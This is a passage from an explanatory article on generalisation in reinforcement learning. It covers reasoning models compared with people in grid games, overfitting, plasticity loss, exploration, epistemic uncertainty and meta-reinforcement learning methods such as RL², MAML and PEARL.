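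*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) presents TheoryCoder-2, which has the language model write these concepts too. The researchers give the model a description of the goal and a few toy examples, such as eating, which changes an object from not eaten to eaten. In a labyrinth game, TheoryCoder-2 produced the concept of moving onto an object, which it later reused in a maze and in Sokoban. A language model that planned its moves directly also succeeded on these simple games, and it processed less text. TheoryCoder-2 removes most of the hand-coding, but its prior knowledge now comes from the language model's training text, and it is hard to say exactly what the model has learned from that text.

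Stronger language models may not need to write a game's rules as a program. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared versions of a coding agent on 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Every version could run code, but one only had to keep written notes about the game, while the others also had to maintain a program that simulated it. Across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, requiring a program clearly raised the score in one, clearly lowered it in two and made almost no difference in the other. In all four, agents did best when they also had to simplify the program and check it against everything they had seen, though this took about two to three times as much computation as notes alone. With a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, the notes-only version finished every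 level. The games were public before that model came out, so they may have been in its training data.

An agent can also be told the rules instead of having to discover them. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra read the source code of simulated tasks and write programs to perform them. These programs performed as well as or better than policies trained by reinforcement learning, and needed far less practice, or none in some tasks. This suggests that ordinary agents spend much of their practice discovering how the environment works. People can't read a new game's code either, so the result is better evidence of the value of knowing the rules than of how people discover them.

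### People and reasoning models in the same games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar et al., 2026) compared 32 people with EMPA, two deep reinforcement learning agents and eight language models. The people played VGDL games in a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels, and later levels introduced new rules. The researchers count twelve games, six for each of two groups of players, but the groups shared five games, so there were seven different ones.

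The language models were Qwen and DeepSeek reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. They received a text list of coloured objects and their positions, some general information about grid games, and hints about discovering rules. Their weights did not change, so they could learn about a game only from the record of play in their input. The two deep reinforcement learning agents were Double DQN and EfficientZero, which learns a neural model of the game and plans with it. The researchers tried 256 configurations of each agent for every game, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the agents' slow learning.

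To measure discovery, the researchers counted the steps each player took to win a level for the first time. They then calculated the distance between each agent's distribution of step counts and the human distribution, where zero means the two are identical. They used a logarithmic scale, so the difference between 10 and 100 steps is as large as the difference between 100 and 1,000.

| Player | Distance from human discovery times | Levels won | Median steps for later wins on the same level |
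|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 75% | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | – | 40 |

The reasoning models found solutions at roughly human speed, and all but one were closer to the human times than EMPA was. But these times cover only the levels that a player won. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, won 12 of 108 levels, so its fairly small distance from the human times does not mean that it played like a person. EfficientZero's times, which were far from the human times, include its practice on three easier warm-up levels that the researchers designed for each game.

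The percentages of levels won are also hard to compare. In the original experiment, people moved to the next level after 60 seconds whether they had won or not. A model had to win a level twice in a row to move on, and the levels it never reached seem to count as failures. Another set of figures in the study appears to include only the levels that players reached. By that count, the models won 50% to 87% of levels and people won 76%. The best models may therefore have been about as good as people at the levels they attempted, but some got stuck early. The models did well in Bait and Zelda, a game about collecting keys while avoiding monsters, and much worse in Lemmings, where the player digs tunnels to guide creatures to safety.

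People improved more once they had won a level. Their median for a first win, averaged over the games, was 73 steps, and winning the same level again took a median of only 32. The reasoning models needed 45 to 88 steps for later wins. Botos and colleagues found that some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including its detours, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it.

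The models did much worse without written reasoning. When the researchers switched it off and left only past observations and actions in the record, the models won 13% to 31% of levels. DeepSeek V3.2, previously the best by this measure, fell from 65% to 18%. The change removed both the model's chance to think before each move and its notes from earlier moves, so we can't tell which loss mattered more.

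### Is it fair to compare an adult with an untrained network?

Comparing a person and a network by steps of play is arguably unfair, because it counts all of the network's learning but leaves out most of the person's.

The complaint is justified if the comparison is meant to show that people have a better learning algorithm. Double DQN's slow progress could come from a poor learning method, a lack of prior knowledge, or both, and the number of steps doesn't show which. But the gap still matters to anyone who needs an agent to handle an unfamiliar task, wherever people's advantage comes from. Tsividis and colleagues make a similar reply, saying that they do not present deep reinforcement learning as a theory of how people learn, and that they use the gap to estimate how much an agent could gain from human-like knowledge, exploration and planning.

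A contest in which everyone starts equal may not be possible, and stating what each player knew at the start is more informative than looking for a perfectly fair match. Botos and colleagues point out that every type of agent in their study had some relevant information. The reasoning models had learned from huge collections of text that the researchers could not inspect, EMPA had the language in which the games were written, and the deep reinforcement learning agents had trained on the levels themselves. Other conditions also favoured the programs. In the 90-game study, for example, the game waited for a program to choose its move but kept running while a person was thinking.

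The reasoning models, like people, start with broad knowledge, and when they win a new level they take about as many steps as people do. This is some evidence that deep reinforcement learning agents are slow largely because they start with so little knowledge. But the models also differ from those agents in size, design and training, and they did far worse without written reasoning, so knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A cleaner test would give the same kind of network different amounts of earlier experience and compare how fast it learns something new. Tsividis and colleagues left open whether machines could acquire human-like priors from experience alone, and named meta-learning as one way to try.

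## Why does good training performance fail to carry over?

Many policies can earn a perfect score on the same training levels, but only some work on new levels. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent using only its training score, so it cannot directly favour the policies that generalise. Researchers have found several ways training produces policies that fail on new levels. A more basic problem would remain even if an agent played its training levels perfectly.

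### Misleading cues

In the game Sonic the Hedgehog, the clouds scroll past as the player runs to the right, and a timer counts on the scoreboard in the corner of the screen. Both show roughly how far the player has got through a familiar level. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving right, and tested them on 11 others. They mapped which parts of the screen influenced the agent and found that the timer and background objects stood out. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average score on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The gain was only about 10%, which suggests the scoreboard was at most part of the problem.

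Observational overfitting means relying on parts of an observation that accompany reward in training but have no effect on the task. Song and colleagues write an observation as

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where s is the true state of the game, f gives the useful features, which work the same way in every level, g_θ gives incidental features that depend on the level θ, and h combines the two.

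Suppose the correct steering angle equals a feature f, and in the agent's only training level an incidental feature g always equals f. A policy that steers by w₁f + w₂g is perfect in that level whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Gradient descent, which improves a network through many small adjustments to its weights, changes both weights equally because f and g have the same values. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.5. In a new level where g is unrelated to f, the policy still gives g half the weight, so it steers badly. Song and colleagues proved a related result for a simple linear control problem. They showed that gradient descent from random starting weights never removes the irrelevant part of the policy, so some gap between training and test performance is unavoidable.

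The design of the network also affects how well an agent generalises. In one experiment, 16 types of network trained on 100 CoinRun levels all scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on those levels, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5.

### Memorising levels to predict the score

Algorithms such as PPO often train one network both to choose actions and to estimate the value of each situation, meaning the return the agent can still expect from there. The algorithm uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that estimating value takes more information than choosing a good action, and that the network gets the extra information by memorising the levels it trains on.

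In the ProcGen game Ninja, for example, an agent gets 10 points for reaching the goal. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of objects, and in both the correct move is to go right. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening position is worth 10 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 7.9 points in the short level and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1 in the long one. Nothing useful on the screen shows how long each level is, but the short one has a black background and the long one a blue background. The network can therefore predict the value by learning that black means a short level. This doesn't help in other levels, and the same features also influence the network's choice of actions.

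When Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels, the agents with more levels played new levels better but predicted value less accurately. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because extra levels could have both effects independently. They tested the argument more directly by changing what the policy network had to predict. Simply using separate networks for policy and value works badly, because the policy network loses a rich source of feedback and hardly learns. So they had the policy network also predict each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Advantage depends less than value on the length of the level.

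On four games, this design did better on new levels than versions in which the policy network still had to predict value. It also did better on the training levels, so not all of the improvement came from better generalisation.

### Networks that become worse at learning

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, and the data change as it improves. Early on, an agent learning a game plays badly and sees only what is near the start of a level. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines plasticity as a network's ability to adapt to such changes. Networks can lose this ability during training.

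In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) measured plasticity loss by training PPO agents in ten rounds on small mazes with jewels to collect and others to avoid. One agent kept its network throughout, while another started every round with new random weights. When each round replaced the old mazes with 100 new ones of the same kind, the agent that kept its network ended with lower training scores than the one that restarted, despite having had more training. When each round added 100 mazes to the earlier ones, keeping the network raised training scores somewhat but lowered scores on unseen mazes. Results were broadly similar in the game CoinRun.

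Plasticity loss differs from overfitting. Measures against overfitting often lower the training score in exchange for a better test score, whereas restoring plasticity should raise both. One of the most effective remedies in these experiments moved every weight very slightly towards a fresh random value after each update:

new weight = (1 − β) × current weight + β × random starting weight, with β = 0.000001.

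It worked best with layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. Layer normalisation alone restored training performance but did not reliably help on unseen levels.

Early training can also harm generalisation without lowering the final training score. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through a dataset and altered the data during the first 1,000. In one version the dataset started small and grew, and in two others many labels were wrong at first. All the networks then had 1,500 passes through the full, correct data. They ended with almost the same training accuracy as a network trained on correct data throughout, but clearly lower accuracy on new images. For reinforcement learning, the researchers propose training a new network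 at intervals to copy the current agent's outputs, then continuing with the copy. In the ProcGen game Climber, this improved scores on new levels but not on training levels.

It is less clear how much plasticity loss contributes to an ordinary train–test gap, because Juliani and Ash changed the levels abruptly between rounds, which standard ProcGen training does not do. However, their remedies also helped in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the data change naturally as the agent discovers new rooms.

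Results from October 2026 suggest that the effect depends on the task. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) tested three simulated control tasks with added noise. Noise could speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks and slow it in easier ones, and the loss was greatest early in training. But in the hardest noisy conditions, unstable value estimates were the main cause of failure. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of randomness in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

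### Places the agent never visits

An agent that quickly finds a good route has little incentive to explore further, so it may learn nothing about the rest of the level. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this problem in a 5 × 5 grid. The agent always started training in one corner, with the goal in an adjacent corner, and was tested from a third. It stored its estimates in a table with a separate entry for every square and action, not in a neural network, so misleading cues and plasticity loss could not affect the result.

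The researchers compared two ways of exploring. The common "ε-greedy" method usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. The other method picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in square s, N(s, a) counts how often the agent has tried it, t is the total number of steps so far, and c sets the strength of the bonus. An action the agent has rarely tried gets a large bonus. Both methods quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the agent with the bonus reliably took the best route over 100 runs, while the ε-greedy agent did worse and its results varied widely.

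The test corner was reachable during training, so an agent that explored more could have learned to handle it. Exploration also matters for levels the agent cannot visit in advance, because a small mistake there can put it in the kind of awkward position that a skilled player rarely gets into during training. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) argues that exploration can help even with states that training can never reach. Its method in effect gives the agent a wider range of starting positions.

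### Why new levels call for a different kind of policy

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that even if an agent avoids all these problems, the best policy for its training levels can still be a poor one for new levels, because the agent is uncertain about the new levels and has never had to deal with uncertainty.

For example, an agent might train in 20 mazes that each end in a junction, with a sign showing whether the exit is on the left or the right. It learns to recognise all 20 signs, so its first turn is always correct. It then enters a new maze with an unfamiliar sign, where, based on the 20 signs it knows, there is a 0.6 probability that the exit is on the left. The agent loses one point for each wrong turn and returns to the junction, while the exit stays where it is. The episode ends when the agent reaches the exit or has made 20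 wrong turns.

| Policy at the junction | Average wrong turns | Chance of getting out |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 8 | 60% |
| Go left or right with equal probability | 1.00 | almost 100% |
| Go left with probability 0.55 | 0.98 | almost 100% |
| Go left first, then right if that fails | 0.4 | 100% |

An agent that always goes left makes 20 wrong turns in 40% of mazes, an average of 8 per maze. An agent that remembers a failed try makes only one wrong turn in those mazes, an average of 0.4. An agent without memory can't use its failed tries, but it can avoid getting stuck by choosing at random. If it picks the correct side with probability p, it makes 1/p − 1 wrong turns on average, ignoring the limit of 20. The average across all mazes is then lowest when the probabilities of going left and right are proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, or about 0.55 and 0.45. Ghosh and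 colleagues derived this square-root rule for a similar guessing game.

If the agent had only one try, always going left would be the best choice. Image classification usually works this way, because a program gives one answer per image. In reinforcement learning, the agent may face the same choice again and repeat its mistake. It never failed in the training mazes, so it never learned what to do after a failure.

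The general argument starts from everything the agent has experienced in training, D. Many possible environments M are consistent with D, and each has some probability P(M | D). If J(π, M) is the average return of policy π in environment M, then

expected test return of π = Σ P(M | D) × J(π, M), summed over all M.

This is also the return the policy would earn in a game where each episode begins by drawing an environment from P(M | D). The agent can see its position but not which environment it is in, so the game is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP because what is hidden is a fact the agent hasn't learned. The maze is fully observable in the ordinary sense, since the sign shows where the exit is, but the exit's location is effectively hidden from an agent that can't read the sign.

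The best policy for a POMDP generally uses memory, because what happens during an episode is evidence about what the agent can't observe. The best policy without memory may have to be random, and may even choose an action that isn't best in any of the possible environments. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One button earns 1 point in the first and loses 2 in the second, another button does the reverse, and a third always earns 0. Each of the first two buttons loses half a point on average, so a memoryless agent should press the third, even though it isn't the best button in either environment.

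Taking a detour to gather information can also help. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper looking for the otters. It can either read a map or peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot learns to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos, however, peeking would work better if the robot misreads more than 5% of the maps.

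One experiment tested the argument with pictures of clothing. An agent had to name the item, losing a point for each wrong guess, and kept guessing until it was right or had made 20 guesses. After training on 10,000 pictures with DQN, the agent kept repeating its first wrong answer when it could not identify a picture. Two modified agents did better on new pictures, one by guessing at random after a mistake and the other by trying the remaining labels in order of probability. All three did equally well on the training pictures.

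PPO normally includes a small bonus for acting unpredictably, called entropy regularisation, but this randomness doesn't depend on what the agent knows. The agent should act decisively in familiar situations and hedge in unfamiliar ones. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a general-purpose bonus can leave an agent far short of the best possible policy. Their method, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these to add up to 1. If one policy favours left and another favours right, the combined policy tries both. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels of three ProcGen games and matched it on a fourth. A LEEP agent has no memory, so it can hedge only by acting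 randomly.

Keshari tested a Miner agent that beat random play only when it sampled its actions, which is consistent with uncertainty being the cause. Several ProcGen buttons have the same effect, so "left" could rank below another move because its probability was split among three buttons. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent buttons and again had the agent take the most probable move. It still did worse than random play, which rules out split probabilities as the explanation but doesn't prove that uncertainty was the cause.

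### How many training environments are enough?

An agent that had seen enough signs could learn to read any sign and would no longer need to hedge. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) examines when an agent can learn a policy for a whole family of environments with a reasonable amount of experience. In the paper's model, the environments share the same states and actions, an episode lasts H steps, and the total reward is at most 1.

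Generalising is easy if the environments are nearly identical. Suppose the reward for any action differs by at most ξᵣ between environments, and the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most ξₜ. Then the return of any policy over H steps differs by at most H(ξᵣ + ξₜ). In a task of 50 steps with reward differences of at most 0.0001 and no other differences, the return differs by at most 0.005, so a policy that works well in one environment works well in all of them.

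But differences of around 1/H per step can make the problem intractable. In the worst case, the number of interactions the agent needs grows in proportion to the smaller of

Aᴴ and 2ᵈ,

where A is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With 2 actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, this is about 10¹⁵. The proof uses a branching tree with Aᴴ possible paths. Small differences in reward can hide the path that does well across the environments, and the agent may have to try a large share of the paths to find it.

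This result holds even if each environment is easy to solve separately, one policy is optimal from the start in all of them, and the agent can sample as many environments as it likes. The limit is on interactions, so sampling more environments does not remove it. A similar limit applies to an agent that is allowed to adapt during the test, if training is meant to make that adaptation much faster than learning from scratch.

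The problem becomes tractable under a stronger assumption, that a single policy is close to optimal from every state and not just from the start. Malik and colleagues also assume that actions have the same predictable effects in every environment, and that the agent can estimate the best return available from any state. Their algorithm then chooses one action for each time step by averaging its estimated value over

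n = (H² / ε²) × log(2HA / δ)

sampled environments. With exact estimates and a policy that is optimal from every state, the result is within ε of the best average return with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10 steps, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 74,000, or 740,000 environments over all 10 steps. This number is sufficient rather than necessary, but it shows that "tractable" can still mean expensive.

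The theory shows that environments can be hard to generalise across even when they look alike and share a good policy. It doesn't predict how many levels an actual game requires. CoinRun agents nearly closed the gap between training and test performance with 4,000 to 16,000 levels, although CoinRun doesn't satisfy all the theory's assumptions. Levels made by one program probably have much more in common than those in the theory's worst case.

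### What the usual remedies achieve

The table gives scores Raileanu and Fergus reported for several methods across all 16 ProcGen games after training on 200 levels. PPO's score is set to 100 on both training and new levels.

| Method | What it changes | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-FM | Passes images through a random filter | 88 | 78 |
| IBAC-SNI | Adds noise and limits the information the network keeps | 103 | 103 |
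| Mixreg | Trains on blends of two observations | 104 | 115 |
| UCB-DrAC | Trains on altered images | 119 | 140 |
| PPG | Trains the policy and value estimates in separate phases | 145 | 152 |
| IDAAC | Separates value estimates and hides how far the level has progressed | 132 | 164 |

The first three methods are forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Their results on new levels ranged from 22% worse than PPO to 15% better. UCB-DrAC improved the score by 40% using image augmentation, which trains the agent to respond the same way when an image is altered. IDAAC improved it by 64% by combining the advantage prediction described above with a method that removes clues about whether an observation came early or late in a level.

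Some of these gains come from better learning in general. PPG was designed for faster learning rather than better generalisation, yet it scored 52% higher than PPO on new levels, similar to its 45% gain on training levels. UCB-DrAC and IDAAC gained considerably more on new levels than on training levels, so they are better evidence of improved transfer.

Regularisation can favour a simpler policy, but when two cues predict reward equally well in every training level, the simpler cue may be the wrong one. Augmentation relies on a researcher's assumption about what is irrelevant. Training an agent to ignore colour helps if colour is decoration, but hurts if red doors are locked and green doors are open in the next game. Separating the value estimates from the policy removes one cause of memorising levels, but gives the agent no information about levels it has never seen.

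An agent that explores better learns more from the levels it already has. Jiang and colleagues extended their grid experiment to neural networks with a method called EDE, in which the agent trains several value estimates and explores where they differ. These differences suggest that the agent lacks experience, which more practice can provide, but practice can't remove unpredictability in the game itself. EDE's median score on new ProcGen levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it was based on, and its average was similar to IDAAC's. But even an agent that knew all 200 training levels completely may not know what an object does if that object appears only in new levels.

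Another approach is to change the reward during training. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a PPO agent in a few environments and measure its total score in a larger set of validation environments. A search algorithm adjusts the training reward to raise the validation score, and the cycle repeats. In simulated control tasks with unfamiliar physics, the resulting agents outperformed ordinary PPO and did about as well as agents trained directly in both sets of environments.

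The only outside information this method brings in is a score for each candidate reward. The score can guide training towards a policy that copes better on average, but the agent could find out which physics it faces in a particular test only by acting and observing the result.

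## How does meta-reinforcement learning teach an agent to adapt?

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) gives an agent practice at finding out which version of a task it faces. The agent trains on a long series of different tasks, makes several attempts at each, and is scored on its total reward over those attempts. One task's solution is of little use in the next, so training favours policies that learn quickly from experience. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical robot cook that works in kitchens with different layouts, where the pots could be in any cupboard. By practising in many kitchens, the robot could learn how to search a new one and remember where it found things.

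Meta-RL has two drawbacks, according to Beck and colleagues. It needs far more training data than ordinary reinforcement learning, and it produces a way of learning fitted to the training tasks, which may therefore work less well on other tasks.

### A bandit with ten pulls

The simplest tasks of this kind are bandits, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses between levers, called arms, and each arm gives 1 point with some fixed probability. Suppose one of two arms gives a point with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Their order is random for each new task, and the agent gets ten pulls per task.

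| Strategy | Average points from ten pulls |
|---|---|
| Choose without using earlier results | 5.0 |
| Pull one arm, then commit to the arm that the result favours | 7.88 |
| Before each pull, guess which arm is better, in proportion to the evidence | 8.27 |
| Always pull the arm that the evidence favours | 8.38 |
| Know the better arm from the start | 9.0 |

Any policy without memory averages half a point per pull, because each arm is the worse one in half of the tasks. An agent with memory can use the result of its first pull. If it pulls the left arm and gets a point, there is a 0.9 probability that the left arm is better. If it gets nothing, there is a 0.9 probability that the right arm is better. An agent that then stays with the arm more likely to be better earns an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 points on each of the other nine pulls, for an average total of 0.5 + 9 × 0.82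 = 7.88.

The agent can do better by continuing to learn from every pull. Each payout from the left arm, or miss from the right arm, multiplies the odds that the left arm is better by nine. The opposite results divide the odds by nine. One payout followed by one miss from the same arm returns the agent to even odds, so it should be ready to switch. Always pulling the favoured arm earns 8.38 points on average, and no strategy that starts without knowing which arm is better can average more. This strategy is Bayes-optimal, meaning it has the highest average return for a learner that knows how tasks are distributed but not which task it has. It still averages 0.62 points less than always pulling the better arm, because the agent has to find out which arm that is.

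### The inner and outer loops

Meta-RL aims to find such a strategy by training, without anyone working out the odds. Beck and colleagues describe it as two loops of learning. The inner loop is what the agent does within one task. It takes the data D that the agent has collected there so far and produces the settings φ of the policy that the agent uses next:

φ = f_θ(D).

The outer loop adjusts θ, the numbers that determine how the inner loop learns. If each task lasts H episodes and the first K are free practice, the outer loop tries to maximise

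J(θ) = average over tasks of [G(K+1) + G(K+2) + … + G(H)],

where G(h) is the agent's return in episode h. In the bandit, each pull is an episode, H is 10 and K is 0, so every pull counts. Free practice would let the agent take more risks, because a bad result during practice would cost it nothing.

Even when every pull counts towards the score, an agent can sometimes score higher by giving up points on one pull to gain information. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, with 11 arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave 5 points and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount showed which arm gave 5. A first pull of the eleventh arm gives 0.55 points on average, while a random choice among the others gives 1.4. But an agent that starts with the eleventh arm can then get 5 points on each of the remaining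 four pulls. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the 5-point arm.

Meta-RL is a partially observable problem, like the epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues. The agent cannot observe which task it is in, but in meta-RL it has to deal with this uncertainty in every training task, not only at test time.

### Learning in memory

The most direct design gives the agent a memory and trains it with an ordinary algorithm. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang and colleagues proposed it in the same month. Both used a recurrent neural network, which passes a set of internal signals from each step to the next. Training goes as follows:

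1. Draw a task at random and clear the network's memory.
2. At each step, give the network its current observation together with its previous action and the reward that followed.
3. Let the network update its memory and choose an action.
4. When an episode ends, start another in the same task and keep the memory.
5. After the last episode, use the total reward from the whole task to adjust the weights, then draw a new task.

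During training, the network's weights change slowly over many thousands of tasks. They then stay fixed, and all learning within a new task takes place in the network's memory. When Wang and colleagues removed the previous reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance on all their bandit tasks, because it had no information about which arm was giving rewards.

Duan and colleagues compared the trained network with strategies people had designed for bandits. In the results below, every arm's probability was drawn at random between 0 and 1. The Gittins index scores arms in a way that is Bayes-optimal when the number of pulls is unlimited and later rewards count for less. Thompson sampling is the guessing strategy from the table above.

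| Task | Random | Gittins index | Thompson sampling | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 438.9 |

RL² matched the Gittins index on the shorter tasks but fell behind on the longest one. To find out why, the researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins strategy, and it then performed as well as the strategy it copied. So the network was capable of the better strategy, but the outer reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to find it.

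### Learning from a good starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept ordinary gradient descent as the inner loop and used the outer loop to find weights from which it works quickly. Their method, MAML, starts every task with the same weights θ. It plays a few episodes of task i and takes a gradient step on the loss Lᵢ, which is the negative of the average return:

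θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).

It then plays new episodes with the adapted weights θᵢ′, and uses those results to improve the starting weights:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′).

The numbers α and β set the step sizes. The second formula evaluates θ by the performance of the policies that come from it, so a good θ doesn't need to perform well itself.

In the bandit, suppose a policy has a single weight w and chooses the left arm with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 0 it chooses each arm half the time and earns 0.5 per pull. With α = 10 and an exact gradient, one step moves w to 2 if the left arm is better and to −2 if the right arm is. The adapted policy then picks the better arm 88% of the time and earns 0.80 per pull. A policy that starts at w = 4 also earns 0.5 on average before adapting, but it picks the left arm 98% of the time, and one step hardly changes that even when the right arm is better. Starting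 at w = 0 therefore scores higher in MAML's outer loop, which measures reward after adapting.

The agent has to estimate the gradient from a few episodes, so the step is noisy. It also can't adapt until it has collected those episodes, whereas a recurrent network can respond to its first reward. But the inner loop is a standard learning algorithm, and the agent can take more steps if one isn't enough.

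### Working out which task it is

A third design separates identifying the task from acting in it. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) introduced PEARL, which summarises a task in a short list of numbers, z. An encoder network turns the agent's experience of the task into a probability distribution over z. The agent draws one z from this distribution, and a second network chooses actions based on the current situation and z. The agent adds the results to its experience, draws a new z, and continues. As experience accumulates, the distribution should narrow around values that suit the task.

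PEARL explores by acting as if its latest guess were true. In the bandit, this is the guessing strategy, which earns 8.27 points if the agent guesses again before every pull and its probabilities are exact. That is about 0.1 points less than the best strategy earns, because the agent sometimes pulls the less likely arm even though doing so gives it no extra information. The loss can be larger in other tasks. An agent searching a grid for a hidden goal may walk to one guessed square, then to another on the far side, when it could have checked the squares in order.

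*VariBAD* (2019) avoids this by giving the policy the whole distribution, including the uncertainty, so that the policy can learn when to gather information. In a small grid with a hidden goal, it performed almost the same as the Bayes-optimal strategy. From the third attempt onwards, it did as well as an agent that knew where the goal was.

### Why training approaches the Bayes-optimal learner

Training can lead a recurrent network to act as if it had been given Bayes' rule, even though it never was. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that choosing the training tasks at random performs the Bayesian calculation.

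If the agent pulls the left arm first in 1,000 bandit tasks, the left arm is better in about 500 of them and pays in 450 of those. It is worse in the other 500 and pays in 50. The agent therefore sees a payout from the left arm in 500 tasks, and the left arm is better in 450 of these, which is the 90% that Bayes' rule gives. The network has to respond to the same history in the same way each time, so its best response is the one that earns the most on average over these 500 tasks. The same holds for every longer history, so a network that maximises its average return in training acts as the Bayes-optimal learner would.

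Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandits, all simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best strategy. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost identical to those of the Bayes-optimal learner. In a bandit with independent arms, a learner needs to remember only the number of successes and failures for each arm, and the researchers could translate between these tallies and the networks' memories. Translating from tallies to memories was imperfect because a network might store heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads differently, for example, although the order doesn't affect the best prediction.

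The argument applies to a network that has fully solved its training problem. The network has to be large enough to represent the best strategy, and training has to find that strategy. Training did not find it in the hardest bandit problem that Duan and colleagues tested. In a bandit with two independent arms and 100 pulls, the agent of Wang and colleagues beat Thompson sampling but not the Gittins index. Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge that either condition may fail in complex tasks, where nobody can calculate the best strategy to compare with the network's.

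### What happens outside the training distribution

The theory also assumes that the agent could have met its task in training. Suppose an agent has learned the best strategy for the 0.9 and 0.1 bandit, and then meets arms that pay with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. It never met two good arms in training, so it treats frequent payouts as a sign that it has found the only good one. If it pulled the weaker arm early and kept winning, it would have no reason to try the other. With unlimited pulls, it would settle permanently on the weaker arm in about 17% of tasks. More evidence doesn't help, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

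According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were, whereas people often become more cautious when they recognise that they lack knowledge. The paper's modified training methods made agents sensitive to their own lack of knowledge in simple decision tasks.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect by training and testing agents on different bandits. In four types of bandit, the two arms were linked so that their probabilities always added up to 1, and a result from one arm gave information about both. In a fifth, the arms were independent. Agents trained on any of the linked types did worse on independent arms than agents trained on independent arms, and the reverse was also true. But agents trained on linked arms with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.75 and 0.25, also did well on linked arms where the better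 arm could have any probability, so an agent can cope with new probabilities if the relationship it relies on still holds.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derived a limit on how far average return can fall between training and test tasks. It is the sum of three terms, two of which depend on how much the learner's settings reflect its particular training tasks. The other is

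√(2D) / (1 − γ),

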